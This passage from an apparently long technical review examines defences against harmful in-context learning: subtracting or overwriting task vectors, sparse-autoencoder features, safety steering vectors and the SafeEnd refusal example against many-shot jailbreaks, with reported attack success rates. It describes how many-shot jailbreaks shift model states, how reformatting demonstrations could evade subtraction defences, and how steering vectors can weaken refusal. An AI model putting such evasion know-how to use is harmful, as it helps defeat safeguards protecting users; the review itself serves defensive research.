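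The most useful replacement task is the user's legitimate one, such as careful financial advice in the format of the examples. It is also the hardest to use, because the overseer has to know what that task is and have a vector for it. The vector doesn't have to come from demonstrations. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes a vector that combines the states of all the tokens in a task prompt, with extra weight on words such as "capital" and "city". An overseer might similarly build a vector from a written description of careful advice.

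Long answers to the legitimate task pose the same problem as the car advertisements. The overseer would need different states for different parts of the answer. A structured record has fixed positions, so it is clear which saved state belongs at each step, but two paragraphs of financial advice have no fixed positions to match states to. Inserting the same state at every token would avoid the need for matching, but it might make the text repetitive or incoherent, because each insertion erases what the model had computed at that position for the next word.

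Overwriting the task on every prompt would also block harmless in-context learning, whichever replacement task the overseer chooses. A user who asks for the opposite of "empty" would get a refusal or a default answer. The overseer therefore needs a way to decide when to intervene, and task vectors might help. Hendel and colleagues found that in LLaMA 7B, vectors from different prompts for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. An overseer could save vectors for known harmful tasks and overwrite only states close to one of them. This would preserve most harmless tasks, but it would miss any harmful task whose vector had not been saved. The distances were also measured on tasks such as translation and converting letters to uppercase, so they might not separate good financial advice from bad.

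## Subtracting the task representation

Unlike overwriting, subtraction is meant to remove only the part of the state that encodes the harmful task and leave the rest, including what the model has computed about the user's question.

### A fixed multiple or a projection

With $h$ for the state at the last prompt token and $v$ for the harmful task's vector, subtracting a fixed multiple gives $h' = h - \alpha v$. An overseer can instead project out the component of $h$ along $v$:

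$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

With a fixed multiple, the overseer chooses $\alpha$ in advance and uses it on every prompt. Projection replaces $\alpha$ with the fraction, whose value depends on the state, so each prompt gets its own multiple and the new state always has zero component along $v$.

As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has only two entries. The second holds information about the user's question, and the harmful task's vector is $v = (2, 0)$.

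| Task signal in the prompt | State | After subtracting $v$ once | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Weak | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Average | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Strong | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) |

The fixed multiple is the right size only for the average prompt. When the signal is weak, the subtraction overshoots and leaves a negative amount of the task, which may be a state that rarely occurs in normal use. When the signal is strong, 60% of it remains. Raising $\alpha$ to 2.5 would remove the strong signal completely, but it would also move the harmless prompt in the first row to (−5, 3).

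Projection avoids these errors, but it assumes that zero means "no task". If ordinary prompts have an average of 0.5 in the first entry, zero is too low. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) measures activations relative to their mean $\mu$ over neutral text. That method keeps a chosen subspace and discards the rest, but the same reference point also works for removal:

$$h' = h - \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

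In the example, every prompt would end up at (0.5, 3). Choosing between the two reference points is much like choosing between zero and mean ablation.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it helps to measure a state before editing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares adding a fixed vector everywhere with two methods that edit only the tokens whose activations fall below a learned threshold. In tests with malicious system prompts that made a model dishonest or dismissive, the selective methods preserved general abilities better. The evidence is indirect because these methods pushed the model toward good behaviour and did not remove a task learned from demonstrations.

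### How demonstrations add up

The task signal probably varies between real prompts too, because each demonstration contributes a part of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these parts, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They took the function vector of a single prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for that demonstration. Finally, they looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector:

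$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

A single set of weights fitted to a whole batch of prompts still gave a close approximation. The rebuilt and real vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding the rebuilt vector to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

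Some demonstrations contribute more than others. On ordinary tasks, the function-vector heads tended to attend more to later demonstrations. They also attended more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones. For example, "cut → cut" fits both copying and the past tense, while "walk → walked" fits only the past tense. In prompts with ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 61% of the attention. Their share was 32% when the researchers stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another.

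Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a prompt has four demonstrations with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each harmful demonstration has a component of 5 along the harmful task's direction, and each harmless one has none.

| Harmful demonstrations | Task signal | After subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the last | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The right multiple therefore depends on how many demonstrations are harmful, where they are in the prompt and how clearly they show the task. It doesn't necessarily grow with the length of the prompt, because each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. An overseer who chose $\alpha$ using prompts with only harmful demonstrations would probably subtract too much on mixed ones.

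The additive structure also suggests a narrower edit, subtracting $w_i v_i$ only for the harmful demonstrations. But the overseer would have to know which demonstrations are harmful, and could then delete them or block attention to them instead.

Wang and colleagues added vectors rather than subtracting them, and used simple tasks with short answers. Their prompts had up to ten demonstrations, apart from a preliminary check with 20. They note that the sum describes only the output of the function-vector heads, so task signals could still compete or interact in later layers.

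### Adding a task and removing it

Subtracting a vector that can induce a task may not remove the task, even with the right multiple, because other components may also carry the task signal, as with single heads. Suppose two groups of heads each write a signal of 3, and the model performs the task whenever the total is at least 2. Adding the first group's vector to an empty prompt gives 3, so the model performs the task. Subtracting that vector from a prompt with demonstrations leaves the second group's 3, so the model still performs the task.

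An experiment in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to rule out other routes. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts that demonstrate factual relations, along with corrupted versions whose demonstrations no longer shared one consistent relation. They then copied part of the model's state from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to corruption, while copying everything outside the subspace restored none.

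This is strong evidence that the subspace carries enough information to perform the task, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. When the researchers copied the other dimensions, the subspace still held the signal from the corrupted prompt, which could have outweighed any correct information elsewhere. A direct test of removal would start from an intact prompt and project out the subspace:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

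where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have another route. Tang and colleagues themselves caution that their results don't mean the full mechanism is low-dimensional. A subspace of about 70 dimensions for a family of relations also suggests that removing one direction might not be enough.

A model may also represent familiar and new tasks in different places. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of a biased die, where each set of probabilities is a task. For tasks seen in training, the state was roughly a blend of learned task vectors:

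$$h \approx \mu + \sum_k \beta_k \theta_k + \nu$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, $\beta_k$ is approximately the probability of that task given the prompt, and $\nu$ depends on the current token. For new tasks, models trained on enough different tasks used a subspace almost perpendicular to these vectors.

If large models work the same way, projecting out known task vectors would have little effect on a task the model learns from the prompt alone. This would preserve a user's private labelling code, but also any unfamiliar harmful task. Reckless financial advice is probably familiar from training data, so it might be easier to remove than a harmful procedure that exists only in the prompt.

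Timing is another difficulty, because a function vector is a sum of outputs from heads in different layers. In the 24-layer models that Wang studied, some of the heads that support the demonstrated answer are in layers 21 to 23. An overseer who subtracts the full sum at layer 8 removes contributions that later heads have not yet made, so the state is too low in the task direction until those heads add their part. If the layers only added their outputs together, the errors would cancel by the end, but the layers in between compute on the distorted state.

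The overseer could avoid this by subtracting each head's task average $\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$ where the head produces it:

$$a_{\ell j} \leftarrow a_{\ell j} - \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Subtracting the task representation removes the head's average for the task and keeps its deviation on the current prompt, whereas mean ablation over the same prompts does the opposite. Choosing heads by sign matters here too.

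The vector might also encode a different task from the intended one. Suppose an overseer extracts a vector for each shift from zero to 11 months, but the vectors all encode "a neighbouring month". Adding them could still raise average accuracy over all the shifts, because a neighbour is sometimes the right answer for shifts of one and 11 months. Subtracting the vector for "three months later" would then target the wrong task. The overseer could catch this error by reading the answers that each vector produces, as well as checking whether accuracy rises.

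### The prompt's format changes the vector

A function vector also depends on how the demonstrations are written. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and translation, in four Llama and Qwen models. They wrote prompts for each relation in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, a vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to one from multiple-choice prompts.

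This matters for blocking because subtracting a perpendicular vector $v'$ leaves the original signal unchanged:

$$(h - \alpha v') \cdot v = h \cdot v - \alpha\,(v' \cdot v) = h \cdot v$$

An overseer who extracted a harmful task's vector from multiple-choice prompts might therefore remove almost none of the task from an open-ended prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the relation the same way across formats. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and gave the head a high score if prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs, whatever their format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. In every model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four heads in common.

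They then added antonym vectors to prompts that contained three antonym examples followed by two translations into French. Without the vectors, Llama 3.1 70B's top prediction for the query "salty" was the start of the French translation. The table shows the token whose likelihood each vector increased most.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
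| French, open-ended | "su", probably the start of "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Concept vectors are probably less effective at removing a task in any format than this example suggests. They usually had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. When the researchers copied activations from one format to another, the function-vector heads still had the largest effect on the answers. Subtracting a concept vector might therefore remove an abstract representation of the task without stopping the model from performing it.

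The harmful behaviour can survive a change of format. Liu and colleagues wrote harmful demonstrations for Gemini as Markdown, XML, JSON lines and a transcript, then tested the model on questions chosen to bring out bad traits. In every format, misalignment was 51 to 68 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents. Someone trying to avoid a subtraction defence could therefore change the format and keep the harmful effect. However, these four formats may not differ enough to change the vector, since they are all open-ended.

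Function vectors also overlap between tasks. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts showed different relations. Projecting one of these vectors out of another would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}$, or about 44%, of its length. If harmful and harmless tasks overlap this much, removing a harmful task's vector would also remove most of what the model uses for the harmless tasks.

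A sensible fix is to first subtract the average over many tasks from each task's vector, so that the vector contains only what distinguishes that task. Yan and colleagues define task vectors this way, as deviations from an overall mean. Subtracting the average should reduce unintended damage, though it might also leave more of the harmful task in place.

### In-context vectors from paired examples

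At around the same time as function vectors appeared, Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou (a different group from Liu and colleagues above) proposed in-context vectors. These don't require a search for important heads. Their method starts with pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence $x_i$ and a polite rewrite $y_i$, and computes the difference in the model's activations for each pair:

$$\Delta_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$$

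The in-context vector is the main direction that these differences share. The method adds this vector at every layer and token position, which is a much broader intervention than adding a function vector at one layer.

Reversing the vector's sign pushes the text the other way, in this case from polite toward toxic. Swapping the two texts in every pair has the same result because it reverses every difference. So if an overseer builds a vector from careful and reckless answers, subtracting the "reckless" direction is the same as adding the "careful" one, which is how in-context safety vectors work.

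*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of vector on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Function vectors did better on precise tasks, such as antonyms and capital cities, and in-context vectors did better at changing the tone of a text. The table shows some of the results, all from prompts without demonstrations.

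| Measure | Unmodified | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalizing words, accuracy | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxification, answers not flagged as unsafe | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Detoxification, word diversity score | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| Positive rewriting, answers with positive sentiment | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive rewriting, word diversity score | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |

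The way of writing the paired examples that gave 96.2% for detoxification also made the text much less fluent, and some outputs were only repeated fragments. The researchers did not grade the most repetitive outputs, so the 96.2% excludes them. Writing the pairs as Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou did made the text much more fluent but weakened the effect.

The function vector's poor results on tone matter for blocking because reckless advice is more like a change of tone than like capitalizing a word. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors worked well on tasks where a few heads had a large effect on the answer, and poorly on tasks like detoxification, where no heads did. If no heads have a large effect on reckless advice either, a function vector may not contain much of the task, and subtracting it would leave most of the task in the model.

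In-context vectors would probably capture more of the behaviour, but subtracting them could do more damage. The highest usable strength of in-context vectors varied widely between tasks. Changing the strength of function vectors made the text incoherent, although Wang and colleagues and Opiełka and colleagues varied it in experiments that mostly measured a single next token. This suggests that a value of $\alpha$ that works for one-word answers may make a paragraph incoherent.

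### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

A narrower approach breaks the task representation into smaller parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to study simple tasks in Gemma-1 2B.

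Passing a task vector directly through the autoencoder gave many irrelevant features. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the model's error on the task when the rebuilt vector is added to a prompt without demonstrations. The second term penalizes large weights and drives many of them to zero. Across several models, this removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the task.

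They found two types of task feature. Detection features respond when a task has just been completed, such as at "cold" in "hot → cold". On demonstration prompts, 97% of their activation was on the answers. Execution features respond just before an answer is due, and 90% of their activation was on the arrows. In ordinary text, an antonym execution feature responds at "and" in "hot and cold". Removing the detection features substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution features for most tasks, so the first type seems to help activate the second. (The researchers held attention patterns fixed in this test, so it doesn't show whether the model could compensate by attending to different tokens.)

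They also tested whether removing features for one task damages others, which is the most direct evidence on selectivity for any of the methods in this section. They measured performance as

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is a score for the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the part left after the removal, and $\emptyset$ is the baseline with all the studied components removed. If the full model scores −1, the baseline −5 and the remaining part −3.8, then $F$ is 1.2/4, or 0.3.

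The researchers removed the most important features for one task until $F$ fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. Most of the damage was limited to the target task and closely related ones, such as translation into different languages. This result is much more encouraging than that of removing function-vector heads, which damaged performance even on tasks that weren't used to choose the heads.

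A value of 0.3 means that the task is weaker, but the model may still sometimes give the demonstrated answer. The removal involved several hundred features across the later layers. The researchers often saw several competing features for the same task, so removing only the most obvious one could leave another that works. Related tasks are also a problem because careful and reckless financial advice might share features, as translation tasks do.

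The results don't show whether removing detection features is more selective than removing execution features. Both kinds were mostly specific to one task when the researchers added them to a prompt, but the selectivity test removed many kinds of features together.

For long answers, an overseer could remove detection features from the demonstrations while the model reads the prompt, and every token generated afterwards would attend to the edited demonstrations. Execution features would be harder to target, because a paragraph of advice has no arrows to mark where the task is about to begin.

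### Tests with harmful demonstrations

No published experiment appears to have subtracted a harmful task's own vector while the harmful demonstrations were in the prompt, then measured both the harmful answers and the loss of harmless in-context learning. Liu and colleagues came close to the first part with gpt-oss-20B, but they pushed against a direction that represents a request to continue harmful answers, not the vector of one demonstrated task.

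*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a test that also looked at harmless use. In a many-shot jailbreak, the prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with inappropriate requests. The researchers tried to change the model's representation of who wrote these exchanges so that it would treat them as the user's text, not its own earlier answers. They used three vectors, one linked to the model's recognition of its own writing and two based on differences between user and assistant text.

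Every version of this steering either was too weak to affect the jailbreak or disrupted both the jailbreak and normal in-context processing. The researchers suggest that the model may have treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise. If so, a vector extracted from the harmful demonstrations might work better, because the model already produces that signal. But the harmful and harmless examples may also have depended on the same processing. If they did, a more familiar vector would not make the removal more selective.

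## Steering toward safe behaviour and adding safe examples

Subtracting the harmful task requires a vector for it. An overseer who lacks that vector, or doesn't know what the demonstrations teach, can instead add a vector for safe behaviour. This leaves the harmful task's representation in place, so the model's answer depends on which of the two is stronger.

If the safety vector is perpendicular to the harmful task's vector, adding it leaves the task signal unchanged, so a value of $\alpha$ that is large enough against two harmful demonstrations may be too small against 16. But one safety vector might work against many harmful tasks, including ones the overseer has never seen. A safe demonstration added to the prompt also competes with the harmful ones, and adding it requires no access to activations.

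### A safety vector at every layer and token

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, built a safety vector $s$ from about 30 harmful questions. They paired each question once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and computed an in-context vector from the activation differences. They then added the vector at every layer and token position, and rescaled each state to its old length:

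$$h' = (h + \alpha s)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha s \rVert}$$

The rescaling is meant to preserve the model's abilities, but it also shrinks what was already in the state. Suppose the state is (4, 0), where the first entry is the harmful task signal, and the push toward safety is (0, 3). The sum (4, 3) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 4 gives (3.2, 2.4). This shrinks the harmful signal by 20%, and it would shrink any information about the user's question by the same proportion.

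The full method also edits the model's weights before steering it. Hazra and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers, computed how its weights had changed, and subtracted a multiple of the largest changes from the target model's weights. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model and question set | Unmodified | Safety vector alone | Weight edit and vector |
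|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 19.8% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 23.9% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B, AdvBench | 61.0% | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B, HEx-PHI | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.2% |
| WizardMath 7B, AdvBench | 79.6% | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| WizardMath 7B, HarmfulQA | 63.0% | 68.3% | 27.5% |

The safety vector alone helped in Llama 2 and Mistral on all five question sets, though sometimes only slightly. In WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, it made no difference on AdvBench and increased harmful answers on three of the other four sets. But when the researchers added the vector after the weight edit, WizardMath's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 51.4% to 37.7%, so the effect of this kind of vector can depend on the model's weights.

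With both stages, Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.9% to 45.6%. The weight edit alone gave nearly the same score, so the steering stage seems to have reduced general knowledge very little. Llama 2 also refused fewer harmless questions that look dangerous (8.7%, down from 17.8%), while Mistral refused slightly more (5.7%, up from 5.2%). The steering stage has no separate refusal figures, so its effect on refusals is unclear.

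These tests are limited as evidence about blocking demonstrated tasks, mainly because the harmful questions were asked directly, without harmful examples in the prompt. They show that a safety vector can make some models more careful, but not that it can override a prompt full of such examples.

### How harmful examples shift a query

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured how far such examples move a model's representation. They took a harmful query that the model refuses on its own and put more and more harmful question-answer pairs before it. For each prompt, they recorded the model's state at the last token and projected it onto a plane. They had chosen this plane in advance to capture the main variation among single harmful and harmless prompts, so it mostly separates the two.

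In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the query's state lay among those of harmful prompts when there was one harmful example, and on the harmless side when there were 16. The states for two, four and eight examples lay in between, in that order. Each example seems to push the query's state a little further toward the harmless side, which fits the additive structure that Wang and colleagues found in function vectors.

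Afonin and colleagues asked whether harmful examples change what a model treats as harmful or whether the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway. The drift may not distinguish between these explanations. These models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the plane that separates harmful from harmless prompts may also separate refusing from complying. The drift could therefore reflect a change in what the model treats as harmful, or it could occur in a model that recognized the harm and complied.

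Chen and colleagues also don't report the drift for harmless demonstrations. Sixteen answered questions about cooking might move the query in the same direction, because they too establish a pattern of answering. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the examples' harmful content.

Measuring along another direction might help. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, directions for monitoring and controlling character traits in language models. If $p$ is the direction for a trait such as recklessness, an overseer could record $h \cdot p$ just before the answer as the number of harmful demonstrations grows. A steady rise would suggest that the examples are shifting the trait as well as the model's willingness to answer. The overseer would see the rise before the model wrote anything, so it could also serve as a warning.

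### A refusal placed after the question

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds the same short example to every prompt. The example is a question about getting around security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. SafeEnd puts it after the harmful demonstrations and the user's question, so the model starts writing right after the refusal.

They tested it against many-shot jailbreaks, using harmful requests from two standard sets. An automated classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe.

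| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

On HarmBench, this reduction is much larger than other defences achieved with Llama. The better of two safety fine-tuning methods left 25.0% of answers unsafe, and a method that inserts ten refusal examples into the prompt left 55.0% unsafe.

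The position of the example matters a great deal. Llama's rate was 58.0% with the same example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it after the question. The method with ten refusal examples may therefore have done badly because of where it puts them.

SafeEnd also kept rates at or below about 4% in all four models tested as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. However, the paper's figures for the undefended models don't quite agree. The main results, which are supposed to use 32 harmful examples, give 39.5% for Qwen on HarmBench, but the results by prompt length give 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% at 256. The reduction is large in either case, but it isn't clear how many examples produced the undefended rates in the table.

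Against two other attacks, which lead the model toward harmful content over several turns of conversation, the rate was 0.0% for all four models on both sets of requests. Without the defence, one of these rates had been 100% for GPT-4o. A single fixed example that never fails against such different attacks would be remarkable, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

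The measured side effects are small. On Llama, the defence added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 harmful examples, while the ten refusal examples added 0.3 seconds. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its scores on six other benchmarks, including two with long documents, fell by similarly small amounts. The table shows how often models refused harmless requests on two test sets. XSTest contains safe questions that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest contains everyday questions. MUSE is the fine-tuning method that left 25.0% of answers unsafe.

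| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

These results are surprisingly good, given that the model has to look back past an unrelated question and the refusal that follows it to find the user's question. The mathematics scores suggest that it does this reliably. On a harmful request, though, a model that lost track of the question would also count as safe.

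None of the benchmarks tests whether the model can still learn a harmless task from examples. In the antonym prompt, a security question and a refusal would come between "empty →" and the answer, where the model needs to continue the pattern. The model might still answer "full", but Chen and colleagues' results provide little evidence either way.

SafeEnd may also not help with the emergent misalignment that Afonin and colleagues found, where the questions are innocent and the right response is careful advice. A refused request about security checks doesn't show the model how to give such advice. An example of a sensible answer to an everyday question might work better, but it might also have a weaker effect, since a refusal probably evokes a more uniform behaviour than good advice does.

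### Whether the drift resembles fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue that reading $N$ harmful demonstrations affects the query much as fine-tuning on the same $N$ examples would. They approximate the shift in the query's representation $Z(x)$ as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on harmful example $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size. Each term is the change in the query's representation that a small training step on one example would cause.

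This formula doesn't explain the drift it is meant to explain. If every harmful example contributes about the same term, the sum grows in proportion to $N$, but dividing by $N$ cancels the growth, so the predicted shift is the same for 16 examples as for one. The drift would grow only if $\eta$ grew with the number of examples, and nothing in the argument implies that it should.

The formula also predicts that the order of the examples doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order. But in the experiment, moving the safe example from the start of the prompt to the end lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 4.2%.

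Chen and colleagues explain the defence by adding a second shift at the query, from the safe example:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

But in Llama and Qwen, attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions, and the safe example comes after the query. It can't change the query's representation, so $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ must be zero. It can change the states at later positions, including the one where the model begins its answer. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to behave consistently with the refusal it has just processed. Chen and colleagues report no activations with the safe example in place, so their measurements can't show how it affects the drift.

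The idea of a hidden weight update comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They consider an attention layer followed by a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone, and $a'$ the output when the demonstrations are also in the prompt. The model computes $Wa'$, but it would get the same result without the demonstrations if its weights changed by

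$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

For example, take single numbers $W = 1$, $a = 2$ and $a' = 3$. Then $\Delta W$ is 1 × 1 × 2/4 = 0.5, so the changed weight is 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 = 3, as required.

This result is correct, but it applies to any prompt, and even to a model with random weights, so it can't show that harmful demonstrations act like training on harmful data. Dherin and colleagues point out that the step from weight updates to gradient descent is just as general, since any series of additive updates can be rewritten as gradient steps on a suitably chosen loss.

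Their experiments give better evidence of a resemblance. The researchers trained a small transformer to fit linear functions from examples in its prompt, then compared the implied weight changes with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two kinds of update reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. But fitting linear functions is very different from answering dangerous questions.

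Fine-tuning also differs in principle from giving demonstrations in the prompt, because it applies the same weight change to every query. The weight change implied by demonstrations depends on the query token, so in general no single fixed change reproduces their effect on every query.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of Llama on the 16 harmful examples, give it the query without any demonstrations, and compare the resulting shift with the one from the prompt. A high cosine similarity between the two shifts would make the claim much more convincing. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, but they acknowledge that their theory is an approximation and leaves out details of the architecture and of safety training.

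Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can offset many harmful examples because safety training maps very different harmful requests to much the same response, which gives the refusal an unusually strong gradient. They don't measure these gradients, so it is hard to know whether a refusal would have the same advantage in a model with weaker safety training. SafeEnd could still work if this theory is wrong, since the theory matters more for predicting when SafeEnd will fail.

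### Whether later examples cancel earlier ones

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied a cleaner case of one task following another in the same prompt. They trained small transformers on two kinds of function of a pair of numbers. A linear function outputs a weighted sum of the two numbers, and a quadratic function outputs a weighted sum of their squares. Test prompts gave up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and ended with a quadratic query. Training prompts never switched between functions.

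With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Putting linear examples first raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Additional quadratic examples brought it down again, but with diminishing returns. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first and the query was linear. (With very few quadratic examples, a few linear ones sometimes helped, perhaps because they made the model's guesses less extreme.)

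Recovery also depended on how the model was trained:

- Models that trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries, but they did much worse when they had to switch back to linear functions.
- Models that saw both kinds at random throughout training recovered least. After many linear examples, further quadratic ones hardly helped.
- Models that started with linear functions and then trained on a mixture were in between.

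So in these models, later examples only partly offset earlier ones. There is some evidence that language models have the same problem. Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong demonstration lowered accuracy even alongside seven correct ones. Rød and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the chat model Vicuna-13B. Its accuracy on questions about short stories fell from 100% to about 75% as the number of stories in its prompt grew from one to eight. Removing the older stories helped, but summarizing them didn't.

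A single refusal can offset 256 harmful examples, possibly because a safety-trained model has already learned to refuse and only needs a cue, whereas the small transformers had to work out a new function from each set of examples. The models that recovered fastest had also trained last on the task they had to return to. Safety training usually comes late in a language model's training, so refusing may be similarly easy to recover. This explanation is speculative, and Rød and colleagues caution that their results aren't a direct quantitative guide to large models.

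The measurements also differ. Rød and colleagues measure the size of the error, which reflects even a small remaining influence from the earlier examples. The rate of unsafe answers reflects that influence only if it is strong enough to make the model comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful examples give a signal of 6, a refusal gives a safe signal of 7, and the model complies when the harmful signal exceeds the safe one. The model refuses, but the harmful signal is still 6, so weakening the refusal by more than 1 would bring the harmful behaviour back. Deleting the harmful examples would reduce the harmful signal to 0.

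The position of the safe example might matter in a long conversation, because after a refusal the user can ask another question while the harmful examples are still in the prompt. SafeEnd could add its example again after each question, but a safe demonstration that an overseer inserted only once would end up further from each new answer. The results for different positions suggest that it would then lose most of its effect.

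### When steering weakens safety

Steering vectors can affect safety even when they aren't meant to. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering changed the success rate of simple jailbreaks, raising it by up to 57% for some behaviours and lowering it by up to 50% for others. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector for self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with simple attacks.

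The size of the change was related to how much the steering vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses. If a vector for another behaviour points partly away from this direction, adding it also makes refusal less likely.

In *Steering Externalities* (2026), even steering vectors built from harmless data, for purposes such as producing JSON output, weakened refusal in Llama and Gemma models. The vectors made the models less likely to begin their answers with a refusal and moved the representations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. This shift resembles the drift that Chen and colleagues measured with harmful demonstrations. An overseer who used a steering vector for formatting while trying to block harmful tasks could therefore weaken the block.

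Steering can even cause emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes steering vectors as the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original. Adding these vectors to the original model made it give misaligned answers on unrelated tasks, and its harmful content was more actionable than the fine-tuned model's.

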